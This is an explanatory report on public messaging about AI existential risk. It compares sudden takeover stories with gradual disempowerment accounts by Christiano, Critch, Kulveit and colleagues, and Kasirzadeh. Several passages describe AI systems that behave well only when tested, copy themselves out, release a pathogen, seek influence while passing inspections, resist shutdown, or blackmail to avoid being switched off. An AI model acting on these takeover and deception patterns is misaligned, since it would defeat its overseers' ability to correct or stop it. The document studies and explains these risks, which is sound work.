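# Gradual and institutional AI failure stories in public messaging: ridicule, urgency and confusion with ordinary technology harms

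## Two kinds of story about how AI could go wrong

Some AI researchers, philosophers and campaigners warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, either by killing everyone or by leaving people permanently unable to shape their own future. They usually tell a story about how this might happen, and most of these stories are one of two kinds. In a sudden takeover story, one AI system, or a group acting together, quickly seizes power despite human resistance. In a gradual failure story, humanity loses control of its future without any seizure of power, through many small handovers to AI systems, each of which seems sensible to the people who make it.

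Both kinds of story depend on the idea of alignment. An AI system is aligned when it reliably pursues what people want from it, and misaligned when it pursues something else. Developers train modern systems on large amounts of data rather than writing their behaviour line by line, so a system can come out of training with aims that nobody chose. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) also applies the term to economies, cultures and states, which are aligned to the extent that they produce what people want.

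Gradual stories also rely on the idea of a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal. A city that wants safe streets cannot measure safety directly, so it counts reported crimes. That count can fall because the streets are safer or because the police have made crimes harder to report.

Writers disagree about whether a slow decline can be an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in 2020 that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes Ord's view and opposes it, arguing that smaller risks, normally discussed as ethical or social problems, could accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. The definition above requires that the harm be permanent, not that it be sudden. A country that loses control of its affairs for ten years and then regains it has been through a disaster, but it can still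 decide its future.

### Why a warning needs a story

Leticia García Martínez briefs British parliamentarians for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI more powerful than any person, company or country. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) reports that when advocates open by claiming that AI poses an extinction risk, the likely reply is "How so?"

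Journalists also ask how exactly AI would kill everyone. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had 24.1 million views within two days, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), and a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and agreed with Coxon, had 40.2 million. Axios then put the question to its readers in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

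The abstract argument for worrying about AI is roughly that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, nobody knows how to give such systems the right aims, and a very capable system with the wrong aims would be hard to stop. A listener can agree with each step and still be unable to imagine a single way AI could go wrong, so a story helps by describing one.

A campaign by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, shows what can happen without a story. In November 2026 it released an advertisement meant for cinemas. On the discussion forum LessWrong, rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, objected that the film presents superintelligence as a threat to everything people love but never connects the two, so viewers come away convinced that extinction would be bad, which they already thought. Other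 users defended the film. One answered that many people respond better when the emotion comes first and the arguments later, and another that any advertising is better than none. Neither side had audience data, so the exchange doesn't establish whether the film works. Coxon's post shows that a bare warning can win enormous attention when an insider gives it. People need a story later, when they have noticed the warning and are deciding whether to believe it.

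### The two stories side by side

In the sudden version, a company trains an AI system that is more capable than its developers realise and has an aim they never intended. It works out that they would retrain it if they knew, so it behaves well whenever they test it. It copies itself onto computers outside the company, raises money online, and hires people to do laboratory work without revealing who their employer is. Within months it has a pathogen that no vaccine works against. It releases the pathogen in a dozen cities and cuts off power and communications on the same day. People understand the threat only about a week before it is too late to stop it.

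In the gradual version, an insurer lets an AI system settle claims because it is quicker and cheaper than the staff, and rival insurers have to do the same or lose customers. A police force hands its patrol planning to software that managers judge by reported crime, and reported crime goes down. Ministries begin to use AI to draft the rules for industries that only other AI systems can understand. The people who did this work retire, and nobody trains replacements. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages, so they have less reason to care what their citizens want. Elections go on as before, and voters eventually choose a government that promises to take the decisions back. Its ministers then discover that switching the systems off would stop pensions, hospitals and food deliveries within days, because nobody alive knows how to run them by hand.

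Versions of the sudden story differ in the weapon used. In the scenario AI 2027, as *On thinking about AI risks concretely* summarises it, bioweapons and drones kill humanity. Others have used nanotechnology, machines assembled at the scale of molecules. *A better analogy and example for teaching AI takeover* argues against using nanotechnology with beginners, because they picture brilliant, evil scientists and then look for human malice, which the argument does not need. The gradual story has fewer well-known versions. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told one in 2019, and Kulveit and colleagues gave the process its current name, gradual disempowerment.

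A story can also combine the two kinds, with a slow handover to AI that ends in the danger of a seizure of power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose middle part follows a fictional AI called Sable as it takes over. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, they outline other routes to the same end. In one, AI gradually works its way into the economy while engineers patch each problem as it appears. All is mostly well until an unremarkable Tuesday, when the world passes the point at which AI systems acting together could push humans aside if they tried.

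Neither sketch is a forecast. Every added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true as told. If a plot has ten steps, and each is 80 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole plot has about an 11 percent chance. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. The Sable scenario "isn't a prediction", according to *Resources for Part II*, also on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they rest their case on the arguments in the first part of the book. They claim that a great many paths lead to the same outcome, which makes the outcome easier to predict than the path.

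Critics think the argument depends on the stories more than that. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book offers parables, analogies and one long piece of fiction where a reader would expect evidence. The objection is fair against anyone who treats a story as proof. A story can show that an outcome is possible and that its parts fit together, but not that it is probable. The same limit applies to the gradual story, although realistic details such as insurers and ministries make it easier to mistake for a prediction.

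### Persuading an official and persuading millions

How persuasive a story must be on its own depends on the audience. García Martínez offers lawmakers a 45-minute briefing. She opens with a 2023 statement in which scientists and the heads of AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and lets the lawmaker read the list of signatories. She explains how extinction might happen after that, once the lawmaker has a reason to want an explanation. She can also hear objections as they arise. One parliamentarian assured her that a company's board would stop any unacceptably dangerous project, and she suggests answering such a belief by asking whether boards always function perfectly.

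The method seems to work on the people it reaches. About one in three of the first 70 or so lawmakers publicly backed a statement that mentioned extinction, though staff and MPs had predicted that nobody would sign one. By February 2026, after 140 introductory briefings, the statement had more than 100 supporters, according to García Martínez's later post, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. These figures come from a campaigner and cover only people who had agreed to a meeting, and they cannot separate the effect of the message from that of the patient follow-up.

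Mass messaging reaches millions of people who did not ask for it and may give it only a few seconds. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder, a parent who came across apocalyptic warnings about AI while walking home, with nobody there to answer her questions. Someone who misunderstands such a message, or finds it ridiculous, moves on, and the sender never learns why.

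Success with officials is therefore weak evidence of success with the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares ControlAI's results in Parliament with a survey by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety. The survey covered more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that public concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Warnings about extinction became more common over the same period. They did not prevent the fall, though they may have had nothing to do with it.

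### How the warnings now reach a mass audience

For about ten years, rich donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade elite institutions that the danger from AI was real. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that campaign groups had changed strategy and begun recruiting people who already had an online following. The reporter attended an event in Berkeley, California, at the close of the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for content creators. The fellows included former climate activists and a woman who used to make videos about novels, and they had to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, an account by one of the programme's founders, reports that 11 fellows produced more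 than 260 pieces of content, which received an estimated 7 million views.

Paying other creators to make videos is attractive because it can reach far more people. All the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total, while a single video it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had funded 30 such projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

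Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, told the Berkeley gathering about a video on an experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper, and the video went on to reach 10 million views. Spartz has since moved towards narrative videos about how AI might take over. This is one anecdote, and views measure attention rather than understanding or belief, but it suggests that creators who depend on clicks have a reason to prefer stories about murder to stories about institutions slowly decaying.

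Recruitment has continued since. According to *Meet the Fellows*, a second Frame group of 14 creators was due to work in San Francisco from September to mid-November 2026. In October the Center for AI Safety (2026), a nonprofit in the same field, announced three initiatives to mobilise creators and the music industry. The largest effort so far is probably Team Human, a petition led by online creators who together have more than 300 million subscribers, though that total counts many people several times. Its central sentence is "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it", and it calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. Team Human's website, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, lists questions about scams, deepfakes, artists who compete with copies of themselves, children and algorithms, and then killer robots and human extinction. It doesn't tell a story of either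 takeover or slow decline.

### What the gradual story would have to achieve

Someone explaining AI risk to an audience of that size might reasonably tell the gradual story. Whether it is the better choice depends on three questions.

The sudden story is open to mockery because it invites comparison with films such as *The Terminator*, and even sympathetic messengers can find it hard to believe. Hank Green, a YouTube star who made a paid episode with ControlAI for a science channel, said in a statement printed by The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards the view that "it's silly to think AI would kill us". A story about insurers and ministries has no robots to ridicule, but it may still strike people as far-fetched for other reasons.

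Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, points out that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. The issue lacks salience, meaning a high rank among all the problems they care about. A story about a process that takes decades and has no villain may not convey enough urgency to raise that rank.

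People may hear the gradual story as a familiar complaint about technology. It consists largely of ordinary harms, such as job losses, biased decisions and addictive apps, which existing politics can in principle correct. Its one extraordinary claim is that at some point nobody will be able to correct them any more. In this report, "misclassification" means treating the story as just another account of ordinary harms and so missing that claim. The creators who signed the Team Human petition gave their reasons on its website. One was worried by a July 2026 incident in which AI systems escaped a test environment and hacked a company. Another signed to protect the environment, and a third to fight misinformation.

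## How control could be lost slowly: proxies, markets and delegated institutions

A gradual failure story has to explain why people could not correct the damage, as they have corrected unsafe factories and polluted rivers. Since 2019, researchers have offered different explanations based on the gap between goals and measurements, competition between firms, institutions that no longer need people, and lesser harms that accumulate until a shock causes society to collapse. They disagree about whether the AI systems have to be misaligned and whether the slow decline ends in a sudden disaster.

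### When the score improves and the goal does not

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) offers an alternative to the familiar picture of a powerful, malicious machine that takes its creators by surprise. It begins by distinguishing goals that people can measure quickly from goals that they cannot. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and repeat whatever works. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. The helper has to understand the question instead of relying on trial and error.

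Machine learning, the training of computer systems on data, is largely a way of trying many things and doing more of what works. It makes measurable goals much easier to reach but helps less with other goals. Christiano expects widening gaps, for example, between reported life satisfaction and a good life, and between wealth on paper and real control over resources.

An invented example shows how a score can improve while the problem it measures gets worse. A city has 10,000 crimes a year and victims report 60 percent of them, so the official figure is 6,000. The police force's planning software compares two proposals. Better patrols would prevent 500 crimes and lower the official figure to 5,700. A longer reporting form would prevent none, but if it put off enough victims that only half of crimes were reported, the official figure would fall to 5,000. If managers judge the software by reported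 crime, it will recommend the form. Over the next few years the police hear about fewer offences and catch fewer offenders, and crime rises to 11,000 a year. The official figure is then 5,500, still lower than at the start and lower than the patrols would have made it.

A competent police chief would probably spot this. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Donald Hobson used a similar example to argue that people would catch and patch such software many times before it found a trick they could not see. Christiano accepts that corrections would work for a while, as people noticed bad proxies, improved them and banned the worst abuses. But he argues that as the system grew more complicated, people would need AI to help with the corrections, and that AI would also be pursuing something measurable.

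By then, in his account, companies make much of their profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces create a false sense of security, and legislators pass laws that seem to solve problems but make them harder to see. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they try to use the money to change the world, their advisers fool them into thinking they have succeeded.

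People really would be getting richer for part of this time, so even well-informed observers could disagree about whether anything was wrong. A state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Christiano calls this outcome "going out with a whimper", and he doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that control had been lost.

Another commenter, Tobias Baumann, asked why AI should make this worse, since organisations run by people have always chased what they can measure. Christiano replied that he was describing machine learning as it works in practice, and conceded that advanced AI in general need not favour measurable goals. The gap would close if developers found a reliable way to train systems on what people actually want, which Christiano thinks would in some sense amount to solving alignment.

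### A slow decline with a fast ending

Christiano's essay is the founding text of the gradual failure story, but half of it describes a failure that ends in a sudden breakdown, which he calls "going out with a bang".

During training, developers try out many variants of a system's behaviour and keep the ones that score well. Some variants may tend to expand their own influence, which for Christiano includes control of armies, money and decisions. Such a variant would score well, because a system gains influence by performing well. Its score would look the same as that of a system that simply does what people want. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default.

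Stricter tests may not remove AI systems that only seem helpful and straightforward. If companies give systems more responsibility for seeming that way, that appearance becomes the best way to gain responsibility. Inspectors need to understand the systems well enough to catch any that have learned to pass the inspection without having these qualities. Once AI is better than people at this kind of work, the inspectors will have to be AI systems too, and they may have the same flaw.

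At first the influence-seeking systems do useful work and look harmless. Occasionally one fails visibly, as when an automated company disappears with the money or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources when officials try to switch it off. People deal with these small failures, which is sensible, but it may also mean that no medium-sized failure ever alarms them enough to prompt a larger response.

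Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack creates conditions the systems did not meet in training. A few of them fail, and their failures disturb others. Many influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from controlling what comes after the disaster than from continuing to behave well. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure, meaning that many systems go wrong together. Afterwards people are left with powerful systems they probably cannot get rid of. He also describes a version without visible destruction, in which military leaders give an order and the automated forces ignore it.

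The bang could come soon after the whimper. Carl Shulman complained in the comments that the essay's wording made readers think no robot army ever seizes control, and he cited a Vox article that had given that impression. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication. He wrote that a robot takeover would follow the slow decline, perhaps after about a year, and that the slow half of the essay was misleading about this. He had dwelt on the slow period because it contains people's last chance to change the outcome. Anyone who cites the essay as evidence that experts expect a purely gradual loss of control has misread it.

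The sudden ending is also open to doubt. Richard Ngo argued in a comment on the essay that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. He added that society might not recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this does not make simultaneous coups likely. Wei Dai replied that a collective seizure of power need not involve much coordination, citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders became warlords at around the same time. Ngo later reread the essay and thought its scenario less likely than before. He found it too vague about what the failing systems would be doing, and about whether they would have to control armies or basic infrastructure for the damage to be irreversible.

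### Competition that nobody directs

The slow decline Christiano describes happens only if people keep handing decisions to AI after they begin to have doubts. Under competition, even a small advantage from doing so is reason enough to continue if it lasts.

Suppose, as an illustration, that firms which delegate their main decisions to AI start with 10 percent of a market, and that their output grows 10 percent a year relative to everyone else's. They start by producing one unit for every nine that the other firms produce, so after t years the ratio of their output to the others' is r = (1/9) × 1.1^t, and their share of the market is r / (1 + r). That share reaches 22 percent after 10 years, 43 percent after 20, half after about 23, and about 93 percent after 50. This happens without anyone choosing it, as each customer buys from the cheaper or better supplier and each firm tries to stay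 in business.

People whose share of the economy is shrinking may not feel poorer. If the traditional firms grow by 2 percent a year, they almost triple in size over 50 years, even as their share of the market falls from 90 percent to 7 percent.

The timing depends heavily on the assumed advantage. The delegating firms need about 45 years to reach half the market at 5 percent a year, and 12 years at 20 percent. Real advantages also fade, and governments can forbid delegation, but rivals can also copy the delegating firms, which would speed the process up. Most importantly, market share is not the same as control, because a firm that lets AI make its decisions might still serve its owners faithfully. The calculation shows how most decisions could pass to AI without anyone planning it, but not whether those decisions would be bad.

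In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch describes how the same pressure could lead to human extinction. "Multipolar" means that many powerful actors are involved rather than one.

The story starts when technology companies sell a software management assistant that studies a firm's cash flow and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Automated firms in construction, property, utilities and raw materials begin to trade with one another. Together with robotic factories, they can soon make almost anything they need without buying from outside the network. Critch calls this network the production web. Within a few years, most of its firms have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous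 retirement packages.

Life is good at this stage because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Regulators try to work out how the firms produce so much, but audits reveal little because the firms have stopped using banks run by people. Lawsuits also fail, since competition law focuses on harm to consumers and the consumers are getting bargains. Even the companies' directors cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms keep producing, and they gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not, until nobody can survive.

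Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with strict rules have to relax them or lose importance. Some citizens ask their governments to shut down the production web, but that would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, so the shutdown never happens.

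Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. It can be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by diverting that person alone. Critch draws the same lesson for AI, where correcting or closing a single company may achieve little if competition between companies stays as fierce.

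But competition only partly explains why the story ends so badly. An automated firm that reliably served its shareholders could join the same network, work just as efficiently and spend its profits on things people wanted. The firms in Critch's story don't do this, because developers tuned their software to produce successful business practices, and nobody can read the resulting objectives. The production web therefore depends on misaligned AI, although no system in it has to plan a takeover.

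The handovers of control in a gradual story can still follow one another quickly. Critch includes a faster version in which automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency are doing business with almost every major company by day 150. Early in the second year, they start to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. In 2024, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040.

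### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Their argument starts from why institutions have served people reasonably well until now.

Part of the answer is that people steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and so on. The authors think institutions' dependence on people has mattered more. Economies, cultures and states have always needed large numbers of people in order to function, so they have had to keep those people alive and fairly cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

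The economy is the simplest case. Payments for labour have made up around 60 percent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. People earn money by being useful and spend it on what they want, so firms make what people want. If AI does the work instead, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and firms have less reason to serve them as customers. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, workers moved to others, but a system that can do nearly every kind of mental work may leave them no other work to move to. Expecting AI to replace workers can also help bring this about, as firms and students stop investing in skills they think AI will soon have.

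Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research that links this need to the spread of schooling and political rights. They compare a future government funded by AI to a rentier state, which relies more on income such as oil revenue than on taxes. Rulers who don't need their citizens' money can more easily ignore them, and can use the revenue to keep the army and the elite loyal.

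AI could make a government less dependent on people than oil ever has. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and police its streets, and those people can refuse orders. A government with an automated security force would not face that risk as long as it kept control of the force. It might also be able to predict protests and stop them before they began.

Culture has had a similar safeguard. Customs and ideologies spread through people, and one that ruined its community usually disappeared with it, which limited how destructive an idea could become. If AI systems write, select and even consume much of what circulates, an idea that is terrible for people could keep spreading without healthy people to pass it on.

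Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking say in what happens, like the traditional firms that tripled in size even as they fell to 7 percent of the market. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than before but who still have little influence on the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because automated firms outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

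### How a loss in one place spreads

One reply is that institutions check one another. If AI weakens workers, for example, voters can have the government tax AI companies and distribute the money.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that institutions can influence each other for harm as easily as for good. For decades the tobacco industry used its profits to shape legislation and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and as they grew richer, they would gain more influence over the rules that allowed them to grow.

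Making up for people's lost influence in one area can also weaken it in another. If AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone enough to live on, people depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes and so has less reason to listen to them. Asking the state to protect culture from AI propaganda similarly gives it more power over what people read. Giving voters more direct control over the state has the opposite drawback, because any influence AI has already had on public opinion would then have more effect on government decisions.

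Owning the AI companies may not solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Millidge's argument that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A single country also can't easily protect its citizens. If it gives up some of the wealth that AI brings in order to keep people involved, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, and think the limits would work much less well without wide international adoption.

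These arguments are about incentives, and the paper does not test them against data or estimate how likely the outcome is. The arguments also assume that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this as an assumption that gradual accounts share, but people who noticed what was happening might interrupt that progress.

### Lesser harms and a final shock

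In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the paper that opposes Ord's view, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University describes a slow decline in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event makes it collapse for good. She calls this accumulative risk, and she calls the abrupt kind of catastrophe decisive risk.

A decisive catastrophe comes from a single misaligned superintelligence that can reach almost every part of society at once, and nothing in society resists strongly enough to stop it. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems each damage one area, such as the job market or the news. Because these areas depend on one another, damage in one makes the others more fragile, and society gradually loses its ability to repair itself.

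Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for the harms it combines, which include manipulation, surveillance and economic destabilisation. In the scenario, set in 2040, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack household appliances and use them to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Governments of every kind watch their citizens closely.

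People could live through all of this. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents, financial markets collapse, and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate, and each government is too busy with its own crisis to help the others. Regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh deliberately took almost every ingredient from research on the social harms of AI. She thinks it is a mistake to separate that research from work on existential risk.

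The weak point in Kasirzadeh's argument is the claim that the world could not recover. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but economies and supply chains recovered from it, so it does little to support the claim that the damage would be permanent.

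Other writers sometimes blend this account with the one about institutions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of disruptions that ends when a critical event triggers a catastrophe. In its worked example, AI displaces workers until they cannot afford to live, which could happen without any critical event. Anyone writing such a story for the public has to decide whether to include a final shock, because the two versions give the audience different things to fear.

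| Account | Must the AI be misaligned? | One actor or many? | Does it end suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, proxies | Yes, it pursues measures instead of goals | Many | Not by itself |
| Christiano, influence-seeking | Yes, it seeks influence | Many | Yes, usually in a correlated breakdown |
| Critch, production web | Yes, in what the firms pursue | Many | No, though one version is fast |
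| Kulveit and colleagues | No | Many | No |
| Kasirzadeh, accumulative risk | No, misuse and error are enough | Many | Yes, after a triggering shock |
| Kasirzadeh, decisive risk | Yes | One | Yes |

### What would make the loss permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who have delegated a great deal to AI systems may still have the right to overrule them, alternatives to replace them with, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss of control becomes permanent only when none of these offers a realistic way to reverse the delegation.

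The accounts differ most in how they rule out recovery. In Christiano's story about proxies, people no longer understand their situation well enough to correct it, and millions of systems pursuing simple goals work against any large repair. This could last a long time, but it isn't obviously permanent. Shulman argued in the comments that this halfway state would be unstable. If people still had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage, and if they had lost the power to undo it, they would soon lose nearly all control. A later comment quotes Christiano as saying that misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem gets locked in. So in his account, the loss of control becomes permanent because people cannot remove the influence-seeking systems after the breakdown.

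In Critch's story, people can no longer stop the production web once its factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs, and they eventually die out. The hard part to believe comes earlier, when governments that still have armies decide that a civil war would be worse than waiting.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of control would be permanent because people would lose their bargaining power. People without power have usually gained it by withholding something others needed, such as labour, taxes or obedience, and by threatening revolt if that failed. In their account, nobody would need what people could withhold, and an automated security force could prevent a revolt, so the loss could be permanent without any AI system having to resist them. But the argument works only if AI replaces people almost completely and almost everywhere. A large country that still needed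 its people, and was strong enough to withstand the others, would give humanity a way to regain control.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the loss is permanent because everything fails together, so no undamaged region is left to help the rest rebuild. She asserts this more than she demonstrates it.

The story about insurers and ministries relies on a simpler idea, that people depend on the systems too much to switch them off. That rules out a sudden shutdown, but a determined government could spend 20 years training people and replacing the systems one at a time. To describe a permanent loss of control, the story needs a reason why this would fail too. Rival countries might overtake any government that tried it, officials might no longer need the consent of the voters who demanded it, or the AI systems might act to prevent it. Without such a reason, the story describes a very expensive mistake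 that a later generation could correct.

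## What gets mocked, and whether the slow story escapes it

Ridicule can end a conversation about AI risk before anyone weighs the argument. Within a week of Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, the science writer Philip Ball objected that people who work in AI are not gurus and that their predictions have usually been wrong (*Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, 2026). Gary Marcus agreed that AI poses many real risks but complained about "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, 2026).

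The gradual story seems harder to mock. In *Will AI make us obsolete?*, David Duvenaud (2025) called it a "more mundane" way to lose control of civilisation, since it doesn't require machines to plot against us. Whether people mock it anyway depends on what they find funny about the sudden story.

### What the jokes are about

Most of the jokes target a robot body, an exotic invention, a single leap to total power, a resemblance to a well-known film, or a villain with human hatreds.

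In remarks that Scientific American reported, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that people who fear AI assume very intelligent robots would want to depose their masters. He suggested that AI might just as well develop "along female lines" and solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone. In careful versions of the sudden story, an AI seeks power because power helps with almost any aim and because people might otherwise switch it off, so the story doesn't depend on hatred or ambition. Lee Konstantinou, in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks this still makes the AI a villain. He points out that wanting to cross the street doesn't make anyone want to conquer the city, and he suspects that the book's AI is modelled on a ruthless Silicon Valley billionaire.

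The book's Sable story also drew ridicule for its weapon. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* summarised the plot with a mock spoiler alert and picked out the laboratory-made "mega-cancer" that kills humanity. Konstantinou called the story baroque and thin.

The *Terminator* story is the easiest to mock. Rich Lowry's Daily News column *Will AI destroy humanity?* (2026) begins with Skynet, the AI in the films that gets control of America's nuclear weapons and uses them against humanity. Lowry argues that people who have seen how the film ends are unlikely to be foolish enough to make the same mistake.

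Leaving out the details doesn't prevent ridicule. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, a humorous column for the Chicago Sun-Times, Neil Steinberg put that question to Google's chatbot Gemini. It replied that the scenarios generally don't look like *The Terminator*. This disappointed Steinberg, who had been imagining a jealous doorbell calling in a nuclear strike on the security camera across the street. He wrote "Again, how?" when Gemini added that an AI might neutralise people who got in its way.

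The table compares the two kinds of story on each of these targets, and on one more, the extreme ending.

| Target | Sudden takeover story | Gradual failure story |
|---|---|---|
| Villain with human hatreds | Not necessary, but easy to read into the story | Absent if institutions simply stop needing people, present again if AI systems seek influence |
| Robot body | Optional, though audiences may picture one anyway | Absent until the story reaches automated police or armies |
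| Exotic invention | Common, as a way of killing everyone quickly | Unnecessary |
| Single leap to total power | Common | Absent, since control passes in many small steps |
| Likeness to a known film | Strong | Weaker, but still there |
| Extreme ending | Extinction, usually | Extinction, or permanent loss of control |

The gradual story is best at avoiding ridicule about speculative inventions and sudden leaps in power. People can imagine an insurer settling claims with software without believing in molecular machines or a computer that became all-powerful over a weekend.

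People can still mock the slow story's ending. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi expects people to hand over more and more power voluntarily, even if engineers solve alignment, and thinks humans are unlikely to survive this for long. Someone who finds it silly to think AI would kill us, as Hank Green leaned towards saying, can find this version silly too. A writer can instead have people survive, well fed but permanently powerless. That would still be an existential catastrophe and is probably harder to laugh at, but it is easier to mistake for an ordinary complaint about technology.

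### Whether to say it is like *The Terminator*

The film comparison has divided people who take the danger seriously. In March 2021 Matthew Yglesias, a journalist and fan of the films, played a clip from *Terminator 2* on the podcast *The Weeds* and asked fellow journalist Kelsey Piper whether that was for real. Piper said that AI risk doesn't look much like *The Terminator* and that such images had damaged work on it, because people who picture armed robots that hate humanity will naturally find the whole idea ridiculous. She suggested the cigarette company Philip Morris as a better comparison.

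The blogger skluug replied in 2022 that *The Terminator* is a perfectly good comparison. The films and the real worry both rest on the claims that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. In the second film, Skynet attacks because its operators try to switch it off, not because it hates anyone, and many researchers fear something close to this. skluug also thought denying the likeness would backfire, because a speaker who rejects the comparison and then describes machines exterminating humanity sounds confused or evasive.

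Yglesias took the same side in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He argued that the useful part of the films is Skynet starting a nuclear war, which happens offscreen, so speakers should add at once that nobody is worried about androids with shotguns. With that correction, he argued, speakers can use the comparison to explain the concern in a few seconds and distinguish it from other worries about AI, such as biased algorithms and lost jobs.

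The gradual story loses some of that clarity. A listener who hears "Skynet" knows immediately that the speaker means the end of humanity. Philip Morris harmed its customers while the rest of society carried on and eventually regulated the industry. The Philip Morris comparison is respectable because it describes a familiar kind of harm, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to a permanent loss of control.

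Yglesias also argued, less convincingly, that researchers who see danger in AI should embrace the films because researchers who see no danger complain about them. But those researchers may complain simply because the films are misleading.

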